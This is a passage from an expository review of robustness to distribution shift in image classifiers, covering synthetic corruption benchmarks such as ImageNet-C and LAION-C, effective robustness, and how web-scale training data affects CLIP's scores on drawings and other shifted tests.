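Some researchers would also not call a feature a "shortcut" if it still helps on the new data as a whole. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues attribute this view to Wenzel and colleagues, and reply that the average can hide harm to particular groups. Whether this matters to a hospital depends on which patients are in the selected subset. The X-ray networks that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. Doctors can identify these patients without OODSelect, so a hospital could compare its candidate networks on them before choosing the one with the best average.

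## Does robustness to artificial distortions carry over to natural changes?

Testing a network on natural changes can mean finding patients at a second hospital or photographing objects in other people's homes, which is slow and expensive. Adding artificial fog to an existing test set takes little work, the correct labels stay the same, and the tester decides how thick the fog is. If networks that stay accurate under artificial changes also stay accurate under natural ones, artificial tests could replace many of the natural ones.

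### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The best-known synthetic test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They altered the ordinary ImageNet test pictures in 15 ways:

- Noise: three kinds of random speckle, like those from low light or faulty electronics.
- Blur: poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera and a fast zoom.
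- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- Digital: changed contrast, stretched regions, large pixels and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 distortions comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. Developers may train networks on other distortions, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these.

Let E(s,c) be the percentage of pictures a network misclassifies under distortion c at severity s. The network's corruption error for c is

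CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet],

where AlexNet is an older network that serves as the reference. Mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, and lower is better. Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 65%, which add up to 220, and AlexNet's add up to 350. The network's corruption error for fog is then 220/350, or 63%. ResNet-50's real values ran from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, and its mCE was 76.7%. This does not mean that it misclassified 76.7% of the pictures. It means that, averaged over the distortions, its error rate was about three quarters of AlexNet's.

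Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest distortions from dominating the average, but it also gives more weight to errors on distortions that AlexNet handles well. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 50% of brightened pictures and 90% of noisy ones. Network A misclassifies 30% and 72%, and network B 35% and 65%. B has the lower average error, at 50% against 51%. But A has the lower mCE, at 70% against 71%, because a percentage point of error on brightness counts almost twice as much as one on noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference would do, even one that is always wrong, which would turn mCE into a plain average of error rates. Any reference does put the distortions on a common scale, but the choice can reverse the order of two similar networks.

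A network can also improve its mCE by becoming more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on unaltered pictures before dividing. ResNet-50's error rate on unaltered pictures was far lower than AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), but its relative mCE was 105%, which means that distortion raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. Its error rate on distorted pictures was still lower. Some other designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-50, for example, had an error rate of 22.9% on unaltered pictures, an mCE of 68.2% and a relative mCE of 88.6%.

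ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, tests invariance. It changes a picture slightly from one frame to the next and counts how often the network's answer changes. When pictures gradually changed size, ResNet-18 gave different answers to neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Doing well on one test did not guarantee doing well on the other. Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network, improved VGG-19's results on ImageNet-C but made its answers less stable on ImageNet-P.

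### 204 networks on both kinds of shift

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 conditions to find out whether robustness to synthetic shifts predicts robustness to natural ones. The networks included 86 that used methods meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data than usual. The synthetic conditions included 38 distortions, pictures redrawn in artistic styles, and adversarial examples. The natural conditions were ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and several sets of video frames.

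Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Across networks, the correlation between effective robustness to distortions and to the new photographs in ImageNet-V2 was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation between effective robustness to adversarial examples and to ImageNet-V2 was −0.05. Many methods had made networks much better at handling distorted pictures without helping them on the new photographs.

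Such a link is hard to detect with ImageNet-V2. Its photographs were not chosen to be noisier or blurrier than ImageNet's, and much of the drop in accuracy on it came from how the pictures were selected. Effective robustness on it also varies little, reaching at most about two points among the more accurate networks, which makes any correlation hard to see. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts, so these properties of ImageNet-V2 cannot be the whole explanation.

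A few distortions predicted natural robustness better than the average did. For example, results on brightened and blurred pictures were more closely correlated with results on newly collected photographs. But networks trained on these kinds of pictures had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

Even training on larger and more varied data, the main exception, brought only small and uneven gains. A network trained on 300 million pictures lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 instead of the expected 8.6, but another network trained on the same collection had slightly negative effective robustness. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, and on subsets of its categories. This changed the networks' accuracy but not their effective robustness. The number of pictures alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gains,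 at least at ImageNet's scale. Variety is a plausible explanation, but these experiments did not vary it separately.

### Neighbouring video frames

Video offers a natural counterpart to ImageNet-P. Two of the test sets consist of short runs of frames that people see as almost identical. Taori and colleagues first scored each network on the central frame of each run. They then scored it on the whole run, which included up to ten frames on either side, and counted any wrong answer as a failure.

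The mixed result mentioned earlier for networks trained to resist adversarial examples comes from one of these sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust. These networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on it, but the relative robustness among ResNet-50 networks was −8.5 points.

Both can be true because the two figures use different comparisons. The following accuracies, for a ResNet-50 with and without this treatment, are invented to match the two averages:

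| | Central frame | Worst frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated ResNet-50 | 70% | 55% |
| Treated ResNet-50 | 52% | 46.5% |
| Prediction for an ordinary network with 52% on central frames | 52% | 39.8% |

On the second test, the treated network scores 6.7 points higher than an ordinary network with the same accuracy on the first test, but 8.5 points lower than the network its developers started with. Treatment shrank the drop between the two tests from 15 points to 5.5, mostly because it greatly lowered the first score.

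The loss was smaller on the other video set, YTBB-Robust, at 0.7 points among ResNet-50 networks, and effective robustness averaged 4.9 points. Adversarial training was also the synthetic measure most closely correlated with stability across frames. This makes sense because it trains a network to give the same output when its input changes slightly, and neighbouring frames differ only slightly.

### Drawings, blurred photographs and shop fronts

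In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed the conclusion that robustness to artificial distortions does not carry over to natural changes. They collected new natural test sets and used them to compare methods of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of pictures.

One dataset, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, whereas ImageNet's collectors had asked for photographs only. Another, StreetView StoreFronts, has pictures of businesses to sort into 20 types. Networks were trained on pictures from North America and tested on pictures from France. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50.

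| Training | ImageNet-R | Shops, North America | Shops, France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Repainting in artistic styles | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix, which blends several altered copies | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment, which distorts pictures with a damaged network | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix reduced the error on ImageNet-R to 53.2%, almost 11 points below plain training. The error on ordinary photographs of the same categories barely changed (8.0%, against 7.9% with plain training), so greater general accuracy does not explain the gain. Taori and colleagues confirmed the gain in their own analysis and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points. But no method helped much on the French shops, and two raised the error by more than two points. Hendrycks and colleagues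 also found no clear benefit on clothing photographs with changed size, viewpoint or zoom, beyond what better ordinary accuracy would explain.

In their most direct test of whether robustness to ImageNet-C carries over to natural changes, Hendrycks and colleagues used 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. They called their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, but that is too strong. Four of the 15 distortions in ImageNet-C are kinds of blur, so blurry photographs are close to the easiest natural test. Their results on images of shops and clothing also show no such transfer.

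The two teams disagree more about how to summarise the evidence than about the evidence itself. Taori and colleagues had written that, despite their average results, robustness to a particular synthetic shift might still predict robustness to a particular natural one. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method they tried helped consistently, and suggested that augmentation mainly makes networks less dependent on texture. That would help with a drawing of a dog, which lacks the texture of fur, but not with an unfamiliar style of shop front.

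### When training resembles the test

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offered a more general explanation. They trained networks on small pictures with different augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and then tested them on motion blur. Colour changes did not help, but position changes did, because the method overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, which looks like blur. The networks had therefore trained on something similar to the test distortion, despite the usual precaution of leaving the exact test distortions out of training.

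To measure resemblance, they described each alteration t by the average change φ(t) it caused in the features of a plainly trained network. The distance between a training scheme A and a test distortion c is then

d(A,c) = min over a in A of ‖φ(a) − average φ(c)‖.

This measure is the distance from the distortion to the closest alteration in a large sample of the scheme's training alterations. It uses the closest alteration rather than a typical one because networks can learn from rare examples. In a trial that mixed two distortions, error on one of them stayed low until its share of the training alterations was almost zero.

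Mintun and colleagues then trained networks on each of the 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. The networks tended to make fewer errors on distortions that resembled the alterations they were trained on. The rank correlation between error and a distortion's distance from the training alterations was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions, but not for brightness.

If augmentation methods score well on ImageNet-C because the augmentations resemble its distortions, their gains should shrink on distortions that look different. The team made 30 new distortions, kept the ten least like ImageNet-C, and set their strength so that a ResNet-50 with standard training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. They did this before testing the augmentation methods on them.

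| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new distortions | Gain over plain, ImageNet-C | Gain over plain, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, had performed as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C. On the new distortions, it kept only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept more than half. The new distortions were not simply harder, because five networks whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation showed no consistent decline.

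Even the remaining gains depended on which distortions the team included. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored within 0.2 points of plain training. One of those two is a kind of noise that resembles a distortion in ImageNet-C, although the distance measure did not match them.

A good ImageNet-C score for a network trained with augmentation therefore partly reflects how closely its training alterations resemble the benchmark's 15 distortions. The ranking of two such networks also depends on how many of the 15 are noise and how many are blur. Mintun and colleagues compare the distortions to a test set with only 15 items, and recommend keeping some dissimilar ones hidden until the end. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) grouped overlapping distortions and balanced the groups.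 Their selections predicted robustness to natural distortions better than existing benchmarks did.

Resemblance would also explain why Taori's and Hendrycks's teams reached conflicting conclusions. Naturally blurry photographs look like artificially blurred ones, but photographs of French shops don't look like any distortion in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it on natural pictures.

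### Gradual shifts in generated pictures

Image generators can produce changes that simple filters cannot, such as snow that lies on an object instead of floating in front of it. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used a generator to build *CNS-Bench*, which has 14 shifts at five severities. Eight change the style, such as to a cartoon or tattoo, and six change the weather, such as to heavy fog.

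For each shift and category, such as snow and dogs, the team trained a small set of additional weights that push the generator towards that combination. Multiplying these weights by a larger number s gives more snow. The generator uses them only for the last three quarters of its steps, after the rough layout is set, so the dog stays in much the same place. The team could then find each network's failure point, the smallest s at which it misclassifies a picture.

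Rankings of networks changed with severity. As pictures were made to look more like paintings, ViT, a standard vision transformer, lost less accuracy than its rivals at mild settings but did worse than them at strong ones. Its average over all shifts was the worst of the five designs compared, so a single score would have hidden its advantage at mild settings. mCE has the same limitation because it sums errors over the five severities before networks are compared, so someone choosing a network for use only in light snow needs the separate results for light snow.

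Generated pictures can have unreliable labels. A strong shift can turn an object into something else, so Dünkel and colleagues built a filter to remove such pictures automatically. People later checked the remaining pictures and found that about 1% no longer showed the right object. A picture's style can also make its label doubtful. Many networks failed abruptly at one point on the cartoon scale, perhaps because they began to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet category and arguably not a wrong answer.

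Dünkel and colleagues also compared generated weather with real photographs from the OOD-CV collection. A ResNet-50 stayed about 95% accurate under mild generated weather and became less accurate under stronger weather, but it was still more accurate than on the real photographs. They attribute the difference to other things that vary in the real photographs, such as image quality and size. If they are right, the generated test isolates the effect of weather better but underestimates how much accuracy a network will lose outdoors.

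### Predicting results with real weather and real cameras

Direct comparisons of artificial and real bad weather have given mixed results. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Average scores on the 15 ImageNet-C distortions had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The correlation was 0.87 between artificial and real snow, 0.35 between artificial and real fog, and 0.27 between changed brightness and real night. Artificial frost predicted scores in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68, so a distortion's name is a poor guide to which real condition it predicts. The study correlated raw scores, so differences in the networks' accuracy on ordinary images may account for some of the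 agreement.

Rankings can also reverse between artificial and real conditions. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tests models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in all four artificial driving conditions but lost to it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the four matching real ones. Real footage of bad weather also differs in content, so the quality of the artificial weather may not be the only cause. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026), by contrast, four systems for finding road debris in drone pictures kept the same order on real and synthetic images, though only first place was clear from the data.

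In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept picture content constant by using ImageNet pictures that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed and then photographed again under many camera and lighting conditions. They predicted the accuracy of 44 classifiers on the mildly degraded photographs, first from ordinary accuracy alone and then with results on artificial distortions added. Adding those results reduced the average prediction error by 2.2 points for screens and 3.6 for prints. Tests on artificial distortions can therefore add information that ordinary accuracy lacks, at least when the natural change is in image quality.

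Wei and colleagues also used the distortions to decide which pictures to photograph first, ranking them by how much confidence a classifier kept in the right answer after distortion. The riskiest 20% included 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints, compared with 58% and 36% when the ranking used confidence on the undistorted pictures. On the most heavily degraded prints, the distortion-based ranking was barely better than chance.

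## Are the standard shift tests still unfamiliar to models trained on web data?

Mintun and colleagues found that a network copes better with a distortion if its training included something similar. Testers can check for this in networks trained on ImageNet, because the training set has about 1.3 million pictures and nearly all are photographs. Many newer networks learn from hundreds of millions of web images, including blurred snapshots, paintings, cartoons and tattoos. A sketch of a dog, which resembles almost nothing in ImageNet, resembles many images on the web.

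A shift test is contaminated if the training data contain its test items or the kind of data that was meant to be new to the model. In a test that uses sketches, for example, a copy of a test sketch in the training data is duplicate contamination, and any other sketch there is domain contamination, whatever object it shows. The two affect the meaning of a score differently, and researchers have disagreed about how much each contributes to the high scores of web-trained networks.

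### CLIP and its scores on drawings

Most of this work concerns CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021). CLIP has one part that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million web images and their accompanying text, using a contrastive objective that makes an image's numbers more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP selects the caption whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the data set on which it is tested.

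Two image sets became standard tests for such networks. ImageNet-R includes paintings, toys and embroideries. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet categories and is about as large as the ordinary test set. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) estimate that a network trained on ImageNet that scores 68% on ordinary photographs would score roughly 14% on the sketches. One of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 63% on the photographs and 42% on the sketches.

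CLIP's gains extended beyond drawings. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75% across seven natural shifts. They lost about six points on ImageNet-V2, where most ImageNet networks lose about 12. They also had high effective robustness on ObjectNet, where years of specialised training methods had achieved very little.

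Radford and colleagues suggested that CLIP could not rely on shortcuts specific to ImageNet because it had not been trained on ImageNet. To explore this, they fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image features using the ImageNet training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Among the shifted test sets, accuracy rose clearly only on ImageNet-V2, the one most like ImageNet, and it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

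The CLIP paper warned that CLIP could still use shortcuts that its training data shared with the tests. It also reported that CLIP did badly on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which were unfamiliar to it. CLIP scored only 88%, less than a very simple classifier trained on raw pixels. A search of the 400 million training images found almost none that looked like MNIST digits.

### Five possible causes

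CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, text in training, written captions at test time, and the contrastive objective.

To isolate the effect of text, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained CLIP on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with category labels. When accuracy on the shifted test sets was plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, both kinds of network fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models.

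They then ran the reverse experiment with YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP does show higher effective robustness when trained on this collection. They took a network that had learned from the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the images and text. The two had similar effective robustness, so a network can match CLIP's robustness with hardly any language.

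The other candidate explanations also failed. Changing the wording of the captions sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses has the same effect. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues had already found that the number of images affects accuracy but not effective robustness.

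The remaining explanation was the training distribution. Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to its greater diversity, but they compared whole collections and did not vary diversity by itself. Their experiments show that the choice of images matters most, but not which images make the difference.

### Removing copies of the test images

Radford and colleagues had already looked for copies of test images in CLIP's training data. Let o be the share of a test set that also occurs in the training data. The amount by which the copies inflate the overall score is then

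accuracy on all items − accuracy on clean items = o × (accuracy on copied items − accuracy on clean items).

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, checked 35 test sets for images that also appeared in CLIP's training data. The median overlap was 2.2%, so copies could raise accuracy on a typical set by at most 2.2 points, even if CLIP got every copied image right and every other image wrong. The largest increase detected was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. The researchers could not check how many copies their detector had missed among the 400 million training images. The copied items may also have been easier or harder than the rest. In one video data set, for example, many of the "copies" were black frames between scenes.

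An image can help without being a copy, so Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed close matches too. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, because OpenAI's data are private. They removed redundant images, which left about 200 million, and added the ImageNet training set. They measured how similar two images were by comparing their features from a CLIP model.

One study matched each test sketch to the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image more similar to the sketch than that match. This left a collection no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet was, and removed 8.3 million images, or about 4%. The study did the same for other test sets and trained a new CLIP model on each pruned version.

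| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Close matches in the training data had helped, but CLIP still scored about 31 points above the 14% expected of an ImageNet network on the sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images could not be the main explanation. They acknowledged that they had not removed every sketch from the training data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they deleted similar sketches of dogs, but many sketches of other things remained. Removing them all would have required a classifier that could reliably recognise drawings,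 and it was unclear whether some images, such as a photograph of a tattooed arm, should count as drawings.

### Removing drawings altogether

A year later, much of the same team built such a classifier in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it kept the fine texture of real objects, and as a rendition if the texture was flat or simplified, as in most sketches and cartoons. Collages, images of text and borderline cases counted as ambiguous.

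They trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION labels and chose one for natural images and one for renditions. Both started from a CLIP model already trained on billions of web images. They set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 98% of the images it accepted from a validation set were correct. This made the selected sets cleaner but much smaller, and the classifier for natural images found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set.

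At this strict setting, renditions made up at least 7.9% of the reduced LAION collection, or about 16 million images, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. At a more balanced setting, the estimates were 13.9% and 1.2%. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the collection from which the team had earlier removed close matches to six test sets.

The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million natural images and on other collections of the same size. Several well-known test sets turned out to mix photographs and drawings, so the researchers also removed photographs from the tests of drawings and drawings from the tests of photographs. The table gives average accuracy on these cleaned tests.

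| Training data, 57 million images | Photographs | Renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On the original test sets, the natural-only model scored 22.0% on renditions and the random-sample model 40.7%. Putting only renditions back into the training data was enough to restore accuracy on renditions (middle row). This helps to rule out that the natural-only model did worse because the filter for natural images had also discarded ambiguous images. The pattern held for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

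The natural-only model may even have benefited from drawings. On a separate test set, its filter was right 95% of the time rather than 98%. At that rate, nearly 3 million of the 57 million images were not clearly natural, and some could have been drawings.

Domain contamination therefore explains much of CLIP's success on drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains, but their results on photographs don't support such a broad claim. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the natural-only models had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION data, so exposure to drawings cannot explain CLIP's advantage on those tests. Other kinds of familiarity still could, because the team did not filter the photographs by viewpoint or setting, and the web presumably has many photographs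 of objects in unusual positions, such as overturned chairs.

The findings from 2023 and 2024 are compatible if CLIP learns something about sketches in general from sketches of other objects. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility more directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained small CLIP models on photographs and selected mixtures of drawings, keeping the amount of data comparable, and tested them on sketches of certain objects.

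| Drawings in the training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
| --- | --- |
| Almost none | 19.5% |
| Paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other objects among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| Sketches of the tested objects as well | 44.3% |

Training on other styles of drawing closed about two fifths of the gap between the first row and the last, so CLIP did generalise to a style it had never seen. The slight fall in the third row is surprising, because those models had seen some sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that they learned the shortcut of assuming that any sketch shows one of the objects that appeared as sketches in training. This shortcut would lower the score only when those objects are among the possible answers, which fits the higher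 score in the fourth row. Variety did not always help, since the models failed on quick doodles even after training on all the other styles.

### Which test set counts as in-distribution?

CLIP's reputation for robustness also rests on its effective robustness, which researchers had usually measured using ImageNet accuracy as the in-distribution score. But ImageNet is itself a shifted test set for CLIP. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of in-distribution test set can determine which networks look robust.

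Here is an invented example. Network A trained on ImageNet, and network B on web images.

| | ImageNet test | Web test | Shifted test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 70% | 50% | 55% |
| Network B | 50% | 70% | 55% |

Networks A and B have the same accuracy on the shifted data, but which one looks more robust depends on the reference test. A scores 15 points lower on the shifted data than on the ImageNet test, while B scores five points higher, so B looks far more robust. The result is reversed when the web test is the reference. Each network looks robust when it is compared with its accuracy on a test it does badly on.

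Shi and colleagues found the same reversal with real networks. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. When the reference was ImageNet accuracy, most of the CLIP models were above the line for ImageNet networks. When the reference was accuracy on held-out YFCC images, most of the ImageNet networks were above the line for CLIP models.

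Their remedy is to use both reference scores. If x and y are a network's accuracies on the two in-distribution test sets, the predicted shifted accuracy is

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b),

where expit is the inverse of the logit. The numbers w₁, w₂ and b come from a fit to many networks, including some trained on mixtures of the two data sets. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line.

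Among 107 networks trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, ImageNet accuracy alone explained only 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy (R² = 0.216). ImageNet and LAION accuracy together explained 98%. Controlling for both accuracies instead of ImageNet accuracy alone reduced the LAION networks' effective robustness, averaged over four shifted test sets, from 6.0 points to zero.

The fall to zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to the same networks they then measured. Such a fit brings the average error over all the networks close to zero, and a second variable that separates the LAION networks from the others can do the same for each group. A better test uses networks left out of the fit. For CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION, which were left out, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. That average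 includes a remaining gain of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R and small losses on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

Zero effective robustness on this measure means that one could have predicted CLIP's accuracy on drawings from its accuracy on ImageNet and web images, so CLIP may still be good at drawings. Since the web images include drawings, accuracy on them may already partly reflect that skill. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets are closer to each other than to the shifted tests, and they acknowledge that the shifted tests may no longer be very unfamiliar to web-trained networks. The method also requires knowing what each network trained on, which rules out networks with private training data.

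### LAION-C: six stranger distortions

The older tests are also becoming too easy to separate the best networks. A plainly trained ResNet-50 scores 36% on ImageNet-R, while *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 96.5% for its own largest network and 96.6% for the competing SigLIP2. ImageNet-Sketch leaves more room for improvement, since the same two networks score 76.5% and 77.4% on it.

The distortions in ImageNet-C have a similar problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for images with noise, blur and the benchmark's other distortions, and found them easily. In response, they built *LAION-C*, a benchmark with six distortions meant to be new even to web-trained networks:

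- Mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image.
- Glitched: parts of the image slide sideways and the colours separate.
- Vertical lines: short, bent strokes of colour replace the image.
- Geometric shapes: hundreds of overlapping circles, squares and stars cover it.
- Stickers: small patches of other photographs cover it.
- Luminance checkerboard: neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker.

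Each distortion has five strengths. Networks sort the images into 16 broad categories, such as "dog" or "boat", so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision networks, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory, in a total of 11,400 trials. People saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose a category.

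| Distortion | EVA-G, the best network overall | GPT-4o | Best person | Average person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 42.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 45.4% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 65.1% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2% | 80.1% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 54.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 36.5% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
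| Average | 67.5% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

Li and colleagues describe this as a shift from people outperforming networks to the best networks matching or beating the best people. EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. The best person beat it on each of the first three, although other networks came closer to the best person's score or slightly exceeded it. The human figures also depend on the time limit. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so "best person" means the best of about six people for each distortion, and no single person achieved the 55.2% average.

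EVA-G's training may also have prepared it for these tests. Its developers trained it partly to predict hidden patches of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this helps with covered objects. If so, its scores on stickers and shapes partly reflect a resemblance between training and test, as with the augmentation methods that did well on ImageNet-C. The evidence is mixed, because BEiT-v2, which also learned by filling in hidden patches, did fairly well on stickers (43.8%) but scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes. Networks may also do well by using the background visible between the stickers.

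### Are the distortions really new?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained networks than ImageNet-C is. One is a search that found ImageNet-C's distortions in LAION, which shows that those distortions are familiar. The search does not show that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar. Web data may contain similar images, because photomosaics and glitch art are popular styles, and the code for LAION-C's glitched images drew on a public tool for making glitch art.

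Li and colleagues also use difficulty as a proxy for novelty. If networks solve a test almost perfectly, either they generalise very well or the test is not new to them, so Li and colleagues infer that a much harder test is probably less familiar. But a test can also be hard because little of the object is visible. A photograph taken through a nearly closed door would be hard for this reason, without being new in any interesting sense. The stickers cover 66% of the object at the weakest setting and 92% at the strongest, and the average person identified only 29% of these images.

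The test was also difficult partly by design. Li and colleagues dropped simpler distortions that current networks handled well, then set the strongest level so that either people or a standard network would do no better than chance. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that the test is unfamiliar to networks. There is also a risk of circular reasoning if the same low scores are used to show both that a test is unfamiliar and that networks do badly on unfamiliar data.

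Their third measure, the Fréchet distance, compares the average features of two image collections and how those features vary. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. The distance doesn't depend on whether networks answer correctly, so it is better evidence of unfamiliarity than difficulty is. But because it compares whole collections, it can be large for a rare kind of image that still occurs thousands of times in LAION. Mintun and colleagues' measure avoided this problem by using the closest training example.

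Another of Li and colleagues' experiments may be more informative about novelty, although they ran it to check that the test was solvable. They fine-tuned a large web-trained network on more than 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51% to 94%. So the images usually contained enough information, and much of the network's earlier error came from not having been trained on these distortions. On stickers it reached only 67%, which suggests that missing information explains more of the errors there.

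LAION-C is therefore probably less familiar than ImageNet-C, but nobody has shown that it is absent from web data. It may become more familiar over time. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it, but the images and code are public, and *Back to Source* (2026) already uses the code in work on networks that adapt to new data during testing.

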